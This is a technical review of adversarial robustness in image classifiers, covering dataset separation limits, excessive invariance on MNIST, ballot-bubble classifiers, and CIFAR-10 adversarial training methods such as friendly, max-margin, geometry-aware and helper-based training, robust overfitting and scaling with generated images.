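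Their proof uses a very simple classifier, which gives an image the class of whichever class member is nearest. Take a blank bubble from an r-separated set of blanks and votes:

- Before any change, its distance to the blanks is 0, because it is one of them, and its distance to the nearest vote is at least 2r.
- A change smaller than r puts it less than r from the blanks.
- The same change brings it less than r closer to the votes, so it is still more than r from all of them.

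The nearest class is still "blank". The argument works for any norm and any number of classes.

The distance between training images also limits how robust a classifier can be. If a blank and a vote are less than 2r apart, the image halfway between them is less than r from both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it will be wrong about either the altered blank or the altered vote. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the same limit in terms of slope. If a classifier's score is +1 for one image and −1 for another at distance d, the score must change by at least 2/d per unit of distance somewhere between them, so closer images require a steeper change.

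Yang and colleagues then measured the L∞ distance from every training image in four datasets to the closest image with a different label, using pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives half the smallest distance, which is the largest r for which the training set is r-separated.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Largest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
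| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

In every case r is larger than the usual budget. Test images were slightly farther from training images of other classes than the training images were from each other. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels, any one of which would have reduced the smallest distance to 0.

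Existing training methods nevertheless fail to find classifiers like the one in the proof. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.81% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training brought the robust accuracy up to 43.51% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.51%. On its own training images, the second network scored 99.84% clean and about 93% under attack. It had learned a boundary that suited the training photographs and did not carry over to new ones. (The attack was a fairly weak one, with ten steps of PGD, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.)

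Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the task itself. The argument is convincing for these four datasets. But building the classifier in the proof would require knowing every image that belongs to each class, including those nobody has collected. The measured distances cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these images are unusually clean, and few of them show, for example, a dog that looks much like a cat.

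### Digits that changed class within the budget

People can, however, make the missing images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits. They kept each change small enough that researchers would normally expect a model's answer to stay the same.

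This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the true class changes but the model's prediction does not. Tramèr and colleagues call the failure excessive invariance. Robust accuracy can't detect it, because predictions are scored as if the original label still applied, so the unchanged prediction counts as correct.

A program altered 100 test digits to resemble the closest digit of another class, after allowing for small rotations and shifts. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

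| Method | Limit on the change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Program | None on size, but as few pixels as possible | 55% |
| Program | 0.3 in L∞ | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 in L∞ | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 in L∞ | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 in L∞ | 88% |

The successful changes in the first row altered about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels on average. Carelessness can't explain the new labels, because all the participants agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

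Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the digits that people had relabelled. The next table shows how often the predictions of three of these models matched the new labels. All three got 99% of unaltered digits right.

| Model | Few pixels | 0.3 in L∞ | 0.4 in L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ budget of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

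The network trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.3 never agreed with people about digits whose class had been altered by changes of that size. Its training had rewarded it for keeping the original label under such changes. This result rests on few digits, since most changes of 0.3 did not alter the class, and the ordinary network also disagreed with people on two thirds of those digits. But across a range of training budgets up to 0.4, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did.

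A mathematical guarantee of robustness did not prevent these errors. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a network with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the true class never changes within the budget.

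Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so in-between shapes hardly occur and crude cues can work. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but it is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. An L∞ change of 0.4 barely affects that count, since a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.4 is still below one half.

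Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a better norm could solve the problem. A perfect distance measure would place every image closer to images that people would put in the same class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, one could classify an image by finding the nearest labelled example, so building the measure is as hard as the original classification task.

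Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, which allows a margin of 0.37 around each. But people gave a new label to about a fifth of digits after a change of 0.3. A classifier that labels both the original and the changed version of such a digit correctly can keep a margin of at most 0.15 around each. The usual perturbation budget of 0.1 is within this limit, but the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST is twice the limit. Adding borderline images to a dataset may therefore create a conflict between accuracy and robustness that was not there before.

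### Robustness that depends on missing faint votes

Ballots are a harder case than MNIST because an election office can't leave out borderline images. Mahmood and colleagues argue that any rule separating marks from non-marks will place some images very close to the boundary.

The models that Kamal and colleagues trained on plain bubbles in 2026 show signs of excessive invariance. CaiT and the SVM, which withstood every L∞ attack at 16/255, misread more marginal marks than the other two models. VGG-16, which withstood none of the attacks, misread the fewest, and ResNet-20 was in between on both measures. The order is the same for L2 attacks but not for L1. Four models with different architectures can't establish a rule, and the published results don't separate missed votes from pen rests counted as votes. Still, this pattern is what one would expect from Tramèr and colleagues' work.

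It also suggests that some of the robustness lost by adding marginal marks was not worth having. The plain-trained CaiT apparently classified any image within 32/255 of the test blanks as blank. If so, it would also classify one of those ballots as blank after a voter had marked it with a cross 32/255 darker than the paper. The robustness test would count this as a success, even though the vote would be lost.

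### Which norm matters for a faint mark

A blank bubble and a vote conflict if the distance between them is less than twice the budget. The next table applies this to three invented marks and gives the distance between each marked bubble and the same bubble left blank. The dark ink is 0.75 darker than the paper, and the faint ink is 16/255 darker. The last row shows twice the budgets at which Kamal and colleagues' experts judged the changes invisible.

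| | L∞ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark check mark, 267 pixels | 0.75 | 200 | 12.3 |
| The same check mark in faint ink | 0.063 | 17 | 1.0 |
| Small dark tick, 20 pixels | 0.75 | 15 | 3.4 |
| Conflict if the distance is below | 0.125 | 40 | 4 |

The large dark check mark causes no conflict in L1, L2 or L∞, and the faint one causes a conflict in all three. The small dark check mark is too close to the blank in L1 and L2, but not in L∞. Measuring distance in L∞ therefore reveals the conflict for faint marks but not for small dark ones.

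L1 may deserve the most attention for paper ballots, because the L1 attack did the most damage after printing for three of the four models in Kamal and colleagues' study.

The threshold of twice the budget applies when both the marks and the blanks must be robust. Kamal and colleagues attacked only plain bubbles. In such a test, a classifier could place its boundary right next to a faint vote, leaving nearly all of the distance between the vote and the blank on the blank's side. An L∞ budget of 8/255 would then force an error on a blank only if the classifier had to count a mark less than 8/255 darker than that blank as a vote.

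After training with marginal marks, CaiT misclassified nearly every blank under perturbations of up to 8/255. Either the training set includes marks fainter than 8/255 that are labeled as votes, or CaiT's boundary is closer to the blanks than the training data required, as with the network that relied on a small feature when a wider margin was possible.

### A measurement that could show a real conflict

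Yang and colleagues' search would help to decide between these explanations, and it requires no trained model. For each ballot image labelled "vote", it would find the closest image labelled "no vote" in each norm. Their exact search was feasible on the 73,257 images in SVHN, and the Connecticut training set has only 42,679. The results should include all the distances, not only the smallest, because a single mislabelled image can reduce the minimum to almost zero.

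In L1, a search across different bubbles could be misleading. If two scans of blank paper differ by an average of 5/255 per pixel, the differences across 2,000 pixels add up to 39, nearly the distance at which a conflict begins. A bubble with a tiny tick could then seem far from every blank in the dataset, even though it is only 15 from the same bubble without it. A program that draws marks on scanned blanks avoids this problem if it keeps the original blank for comparison.

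The distances also limit how robust any classifier can be. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images contains 50 separate pairs, each with one vote and one non-vote closer together than twice the budget. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, so robust accuracy can't exceed 95%. Yang and colleagues cite earlier calculations of this kind, which showed no unavoidable errors for standard image datasets at the usual budgets.

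Distances alone would not show whether the labels are right. Checking the labels would require a study like Tramèr and colleagues', but with election officials labeling the closest pairs without knowing which class each image came from. The officials might see no mark on many of the faintest "votes". Changing those labels to "no vote" would remove the conflict without any loss to voters. The experts' budget of 16/255 can't replace such a study, because a connected line may be easier to see than scattered noise of the same contrast.

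If officials consistently read the faint marks as votes, the conflict is real, and the election office would have to accept a smaller perturbation budget or send such marks to adjudication. But if the classes are far apart and the networks still misread blanks at 8/255, the problem is the training method, and a different one might recover the lost margin.

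## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10: which perturbed images to use

If the ballot networks place their boundary closer to blank bubbles than the data require, adversarial training is the obvious remedy to try. Researchers have worked out many of its details on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as "dog" and "cat". Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Much of this work concerns how far past the decision boundary an altered training image should go, and how much weight to give images that start close to it.

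### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues use the min-max objective given in the first section: they choose the parameters θ that minimise the average loss after the attack has raised it as far as the budget allows. On CIFAR-10 they set the budget to 8/255 in L∞. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of photographs and their labels.
2. Shift every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8/255.
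3. Run seven steps of PGD, each of which moves every pixel value by 2/255.
4. Compute the loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels.
5. Adjust θ once to lower that loss, then discard the altered photographs.

The last step treats the perturbed images as fixed, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss fell steadily in practice. With the seven extra gradients, a step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

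The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

PGD searches for the strongest adversarial example within the budget, however far past the decision boundary it lies. Suppose a photograph of a dog is 3/255 from the boundary in the direction of the attack. Ignoring the random start, PGD crosses the boundary on its second step, at 4/255, and continues to 8/255. The network is then trained to classify this final image as a dog.

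### Stopping just across the boundary

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that the strongest adversarial examples can make training harder than necessary. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and examined the output of its seventh layer. The classes formed two separate groups when the photographs were unaltered, but were heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD. The network then had to separate images that it represented similarly.

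This mixing happened inside the network. In pixels, the classes are well separated.

Friendly adversarial training therefore uses the least harmful example that still fools the network. Among the permitted images x̃, it looks for the one that solves

min L(x̃, y) subject to L(x̃, y) − min over y′ of L(x̃, y′) ≥ ρ

where L is the loss and ρ sets how confidently the network must be wrong. In practice, Zhang and colleagues run PGD until the network misclassifies the image, allow τ more steps, and stop. For the dog, τ = 0 gives a training image at 4/255 and τ = 1 gives one at 6/255. If PGD never fools the network, it runs to the end as usual.

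The training examples become harder without any schedule, because PGD needs more steps to cause a misclassification as the network improves. Stopping early also saves computation. When Zhang and colleagues raised τ, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps.

The table gives their results for a large network, WRN-32-10, with a test budget of about 8/255. The figures for standard adversarial training come from earlier published work by Mądry and colleagues.

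| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, budget 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | – |
| Friendly, budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 45.31% |
| Friendly, budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 49.56% |

Friendly training appears to raise clean accuracy by two points without reducing robustness, or robustness by four points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also works better with large perturbation budgets. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, standard adversarial training failed once the training budget passed about 0.06 (15/255).

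### A separate budget for each image

A fixed budget asks for the same margin around every photograph, including those that resemble another class. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, measure each image's margin during training and use that as its budget. Their objective is

min over θ of Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ L(x, y)

The first sum runs over correctly classified images, where d(x) is the margin and d_max is the value at which the method stops enlarging it. The second runs over misclassified images, which the network only has to classify correctly in their original form.

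For each correctly classified image, the algorithm runs PGD with the perturbation budget it last stored for that image. It then bisects the line between the original and perturbed images to find the point where the prediction changes. The distance from the original to that point becomes the new budget. If this distance is below d_max, the image at that point is used for training with its original label. These boundary images get two thirds of the weight, and the originals get one third.

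For the dog, training would use a copy perturbed by 3/255, which is on the boundary. Ding and colleagues show why this can work better than using a copy at 8/255. A training step that lowers the loss at the boundary pushes the boundary outward, provided that the step is small enough. Lowering the loss at 8/255 may not push the boundary outward, and could even bring it closer than 3/255.

Of 500 training photographs tracked, 37.8% still had a margin (distance to the decision boundary) below 0.05 after training with a fixed L2 perturbation budget of 2.5. With a separate budget for each photograph, capped at 3, the share was 20.4%. Fixed-budget training had widened the margins of photographs that were already fairly far from the boundary but left many of the difficult ones almost on it.

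The gains on test photographs were smaller. The next table gives accuracy under a combined test of 320 PGD attacks per image, some built against other models. It includes TRADES, a 2019 method that also uses a fixed budget but has separate loss terms for clean accuracy and for keeping the prediction stable.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
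| Fixed budget, 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Fixed budget, 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Individual budgets, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| Individual budgets, cap 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| Individual budgets, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

Individual budgets make the choice of setting less critical. Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 reduced the network to guessing, while individual budgets capped at 32/255 still produced a usable network. Gradually raising the fixed budget from 0 to 24/255 also prevented this failure and gave a clean accuracy of 58.36%. At 8/255, the best max-margin network beat the ordinary one by less than a point, and TRADES was nearly six points ahead of both. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so its architecture and training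 may account for some of its lead.

The method may suit ballots better than photographs. When a faint vote and a blank bubble are too close together for a fixed perturbation budget, using a separate budget for each image should move the decision boundary towards the midpoint between them.

### Robust overfitting

The published comparison between friendly and standard adversarial training had a problem because its figures came from networks at the end of training. If standard adversarial training goes on too long, accuracy under attack peaks and then falls, although clean accuracy may still be improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting.

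Hameed and Buesser (2022) measured adversarial overfitting on ResNet-18 in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*. Between the best epoch and the last, clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.4%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.0% to 42.6%. Robust accuracy usually starts to fall after the first cut in the learning rate, which came at epoch 100 of 200 in their experiment.

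Friendly training looks less robust than standard adversarial training when the two are compared at their best epochs. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods at their best and last epochs and added a stronger attack, PGD+, with five random starts of 40 steps each. At their best epochs, standard adversarial training scored 51.3% under PGD+ and friendly training 46.1%, though friendly training's clean accuracy was still two points higher. Under a single run of 20-step PGD, the difference in robustness was only 0.7 points, so most of the gap appeared only under the stronger attack.

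There are two competing explanations for robust overfitting. One is that hard images, those with a large loss, cause it. A photograph near the boundary may look partly like another class, but adversarial training requires the network to classify it and every altered copy within the budget with full confidence. The network may be able to do this only by memorising the photograph, which doesn't help it classify new ones. The other explanation is that the cause is images with a small loss, which the network already handles well and keeps fitting more closely.

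Hameed and Buesser compared two remedies, one based on each explanation. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises new predictions that depart from it. This average acts as a soft label, which discourages sudden confidence about a hard image. Weight perturbation shifts the network's parameters during training to raise the loss on images whose loss is very small.

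AutoAttack accuracy fell by 5.4 points from the best epoch to the last with neither remedy, 1.0 with temporal ensembling and 0.5 with weight perturbation. The result for temporal ensembling supports the view that hard images contribute to the fall, but doesn't establish that they cause it, because the penalty applies to every image. Weight perturbation targets the easy images and worked slightly better. Using both remedies reduced the fall to 0.2 points but raised the best score by only about 0.2, so their effects seem to overlap considerably.

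Temporal ensembling also failed on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where the AutoAttack score fell by about six points with or without it. Hameed and Buesser explain that the penalty switched on shortly before the first cut in the learning rate, and by then the network had already fitted the photographs with high confidence.

### More weight for images near the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues start from the view that easy images do the damage. As training proceeds, more and more photographs become hard to attack, and these crowd out the few that the attack still fools. The method keeps the strongest adversarial examples but gives them different weights in the loss. It estimates a photograph's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps before the network's answer changes. With at most K steps, the weight is

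ω = [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K) ) ] / 2

after which training rescales the weights within each batch. λ is a setting, and a very large value makes all the weights equal, as in standard training. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weights before rescaling are:

| Steps survived, κ | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, ω | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

The network classifies the dog correctly after one step but not after two, so the dog has κ = 2 and keeps almost its full weight. A photograph that the network still classifies correctly after all ten steps gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of one that it misclassifies before any steps. Because the network's decision boundary is unreliable early in training, all images had equal weight for the first 30 epochs in the ResNet-18 experiments.

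The next table shows the medians of five runs on WRN-32-10.

| Training | Clean, best epoch | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.9% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Friendly | 89.2% | 51.2% | 46.1% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| Geometry-aware | 85.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% | 53.8% | 50.3% |
| Geometry-aware and friendly | 88.6% | 56.2% | 53.5% | 50.6% | 47.5% |

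At its best epoch, the geometry-aware network gained four to six points of robustness but lost about one point of clean accuracy. The evidence that it reduces robust overfitting is weaker. Under PGD-20, its score fell by 4.1 points from its best epoch to its last, compared with 5.2 for standard training. Under PGD+, the drops were nearly equal, at 5.3 and 5.2 points.

### How the reweighted network misled PGD

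In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed only one detail of the attack, multiplying the network's logits by a constant α, and the entire gain in robustness disappeared. Croce and Hein also rescaled the logits. Multiplying by α changes the gradient that PGD follows but not the decision boundary.

| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, α = 10 |
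|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Geometry-aware | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Rescaling weakened the attack on standard training and strengthened it on the geometry-aware network. When each method is judged by its lowest score, standard training leads by 46.1% to 43.3%. This gap is approximate because the unscaled figures come from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, while the rescaled ones come from a retrained geometry-aware network and the public network of Mądry and colleagues. Running more steps had not exposed the problem, since even 200 fine steps of PGD barely lowered the geometry-aware score.

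Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to subtle gradient masking. The logits here are probably too close together, so the gradient points in a poor direction, whereas in the ballot networks they were so far apart that the gradient vanished. If a network gives the correct class a logit of 1.0, the runner-up 0.9 and the other eight classes 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.21 for the correct class, 0.19 for the runner-up and 0.61 for the other eight together. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy pushes the wrong classes up in proportion to their probabilities, so about three quarters of the push goes to classes that have no chance of overtaking the correct one. If all the logits were multiplied by ten, 99.9% of the push would go to the runner-up.

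Weighting by κ could plausibly produce such logits. Once PGD fails to make the network misclassify a photograph, the photograph's weight drops almost to zero, so training does little to raise the network's confidence in it. The method is also circular, because it uses PGD to decide which photographs are safe. If PGD fails because its gradient is poor, training treats the photograph as far from the boundary and gives it almost no weight, and the photograph then counts as robust in a test with the same attack.

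Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method defends well against PGD but not equally well against every attack. Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the network trained only on CIFAR-10. They report that a version trained on additional photographs scored 59% under AutoAttack, but extra data can raise robustness by itself.

### Limiting excessive margins

Adversarial training can also push the decision boundary too far out. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that it widens the margin more than necessary in some adversarial directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy. If a network still predicts "dog" for dog images perturbed far beyond the budget, it will also predict "dog" for some real cats. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022)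 argues that the same excess margin causes the mixing of classes that friendly training tries to avoid.

Helper-based training adds a third kind of image to limit the margin. The recipe, as *HALO* (2025) summarises it, is:

1. Find an adversarial change δ within the budget.
2. Make a helper image x + 2δ, which is twice as far from the original.
3. Label it with the answer that an ordinarily trained network gives for x + δ.

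For the dog, the adversarial example is at 8/255 and the helper is at 16/255. If the ordinary network classifies the image at 8/255 as a cat, the helper's label is "cat". The robust network then has to classify the image at 8/255 as a dog and the one at 16/255 as a cat, so its boundary must lie between them. Feedback learning, described in the first section, has the opposite effect because its images keep their original labels, which pushes the boundary outward.

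*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the method as a variant of TRADES with an additional loss term for the helpers. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports that, without generated training images, ResNet-18 trained with this method had 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the larger WRN-34-10 had 86.12% and 51.75%. Hameed and Buesser's standard ResNet-18 had 82.03% and 48.04% at its best epoch, so the gain on ResNet-18 is about three points of clean accuracy and one of robustness, although the two papers may have trained their networks differently.

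*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also uses an ordinary network as a guide. The ordinary network is trained alongside the robust one, and the robust network's logits for an altered photograph must match the ordinary network's logits for the original. A dog that looks somewhat like a cat can then keep a fairly high score for "cat", whereas training on the plain label "dog" would push that score down. On WRN-34-10, accuracy was 88.22% on clean images and 57.55% under 20-step PGD, compared with 86.82% and 52.87% for standard adversarial training. The paper also reports a gain of 2.44 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. That is better evidence than the PGD result, though for a different dataset.

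### Boundary examples alongside the strongest ones

Hameed and Buesser train on both weak and strong examples. PGD passes through the boundary on its way to the strongest example, so they save the first altered image that the network gets wrong. This takes one extra forward pass. For the dog, they train on the images at 4/255 and 8/255, both labelled "dog".

Temporal ensembling and weight perturbation preserve robustness, but they tend to leave clean accuracy below what standard training reaches by its last epoch. Adding unaltered photographs to the training loss raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Hameed and Buesser therefore introduced images on the boundary, which they expected to lower robustness less. The table shows means of five runs on ResNet-18.

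| Training | Clean, best epoch | PGD-20, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.1% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, with boundary examples | 84.0% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 48.8% |
| Weight perturbation and ensembling | 81.1% | 58.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| The same, with boundary examples | 83.7% | 59.2% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

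Boundary examples raised clean accuracy by about two to three points and changed the AutoAttack score by no more than 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, adding them to the two remedies combined raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered the AutoAttack score by 0.5. Hameed and Buesser used the test images to pick the best epoch, so the best scores are slightly inflated for every method.

In the last row, the PGD-20 score is misleading about the effect of boundary examples. Adding them raises that score by 0.7 points but lowers the AutoAttack score by 0.3. PGD-20 also overstates the improvement across the whole table. From standard training to the last row, the PGD-20 score rises by 6.6 points and the AutoAttack score by 2.3.

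### Recent results under AutoAttack

Progress since then has been slow for networks of this size trained without extra data. The next table comes from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). The paper introduces a method called RPAT++ and compares it with ReBAT, which it describes as the previous best at balancing the two accuracies. The network is a close relative of ResNet-18, and the figures are for the best epoch.

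| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 55.77% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT, with a larger budget late in training | 77.57% | 56.79% | 50.91% |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 56.27% | 51.00% |

RPAT++'s AutoAttack score is only 0.3 points higher than Hameed and Buesser's best from 2022. Other work has reached much higher scores by using larger networks and generated training images.

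Two kinds of gain in these papers persist under AutoAttack. Remedies for robust overfitting add two to three points of robustness at the best epoch and considerably more at the end of training. Helpers and boundary examples add two to three points of clean accuracy without a clear loss of robustness. The advantage of geometry-aware weighting disappeared even under a rescaled PGD attack. For friendly and max-margin training, the results above come only from PGD, and friendly training lost its apparent advantage under PGD+.

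How to treat images near the boundary remains unsettled. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which again tries to reconcile clean and robust accuracy, cites helper-based training among the earlier attempts. The ReBAT results are, however, a reason not to enlarge the perturbation for every image. Raising the training budget to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points. At the last epoch, the loss was 3.2 points and the gain 0.4.

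## Hard, easy and generated images: choosing what enters the training set

The methods in the previous section all train on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and differ in how they alter or weight the images. The highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 have come from adding millions of generated images to those photographs. Other researchers have studied which images are worth keeping and whether generated images should be hard for the classifier.

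### How many images robust learning needs

Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood most attacks on its training photographs but not on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already reported this gap in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, where robust accuracy was only 47% on CIFAR-10 test photographs. On MNIST, robust accuracy was about 90% and differed little between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few photographs for robust learning.

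To study the question exactly, they used an artificial problem. Each image has d pixels and belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1. It is generated by the rule

x = y·θ + σ·(random noise)

where θ is a fixed pattern with a typical size of about 1 in each pixel. The noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times d^(1/4). In a large image, the noise in any single pixel is much stronger than the pattern, but the pattern adds up over all the pixels.

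One labelled image is enough for ordinary learning. If a linear classifier uses that image, multiplied by its label, as its weights, its error on new images is at most 1% with high probability. Robust learning takes more. Against an L∞ budget of ε, averaging n labelled images brings the error under attack down to 1% if

n ≥ c·ε²·√d

where c is a constant. (This applies to budgets from ¼·d^(−1/4) to ¼. For smaller budgets, one image is still enough.) Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no training method can do much better than guessing with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d images. Doubling the budget therefore requires about four times as many images, and quadrupling the number of pixels requires about twice as many.

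A rough calculation shows why. Weights copied from a single image consist mostly of that image's noise, which has a size of about σ per pixel. This does little harm on an ordinary new image, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights and their combined effect on the score largely cancels across pixels. But an attacker can shift every pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about εdσ. The pattern itself contributes only about d. Averaging n images shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attack's effect falls below d once n exceeds ε²σ², which is about ε²√d.

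The result depends on the kind of image. In a second artificial problem, where every pixel is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more images for robustness. But rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, and one image is then enough. Adding a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of images a network needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Plain ballot bubbles are closer to MNIST, although the same rounding would erase a faint check mark.

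Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 house-number photographs. Clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

Some of the extra images can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether an attack changes the classifier's answer, so training can reduce it without labels. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple models that extra images can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary training before narrowing it.

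### Generated images and the best CIFAR-10 score

Photographing millions of new images for CIFAR-10 was impractical, so researchers trained generators to produce them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, credit Gowal and colleagues (2021), among others, with showing that large generated sets improve adversarial training. Wang and colleagues (2023) used higher-quality generated images and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Peng and colleagues raised this to 71.07% by changing the classifier's architecture.

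Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 74% by training on 300 million different generated images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of networks with built-in guarantees of robustness, still reports 74% as the best result. In the previous section, the best ResNet-18-sized network trained without extra data scored 51%, though larger networks account for part of the difference.

To find out what limits the score, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of the generated images are closer to those of real ones. Their generators ranged from an FID of 35.54 to 1.65. They fitted the loss with a formula that can be written as

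loss = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^b / D^β + E(1 + FID)^e

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More images reduce the second term. The third remains however many images there are, and only better images reduce it.

Image quality also affects how best to divide extra computing power between a larger network and more images. When computing power increased tenfold, the best choice with the worst generator was a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With one of the best generators, it was a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images.

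The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the network that reached 74% used. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better training methods and architectures as well as more data.

The attack may explain the ceiling, because it can change what an image appears to show. In a small study, people looked at images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" on one image. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem on MNIST, with much larger changes to the images.

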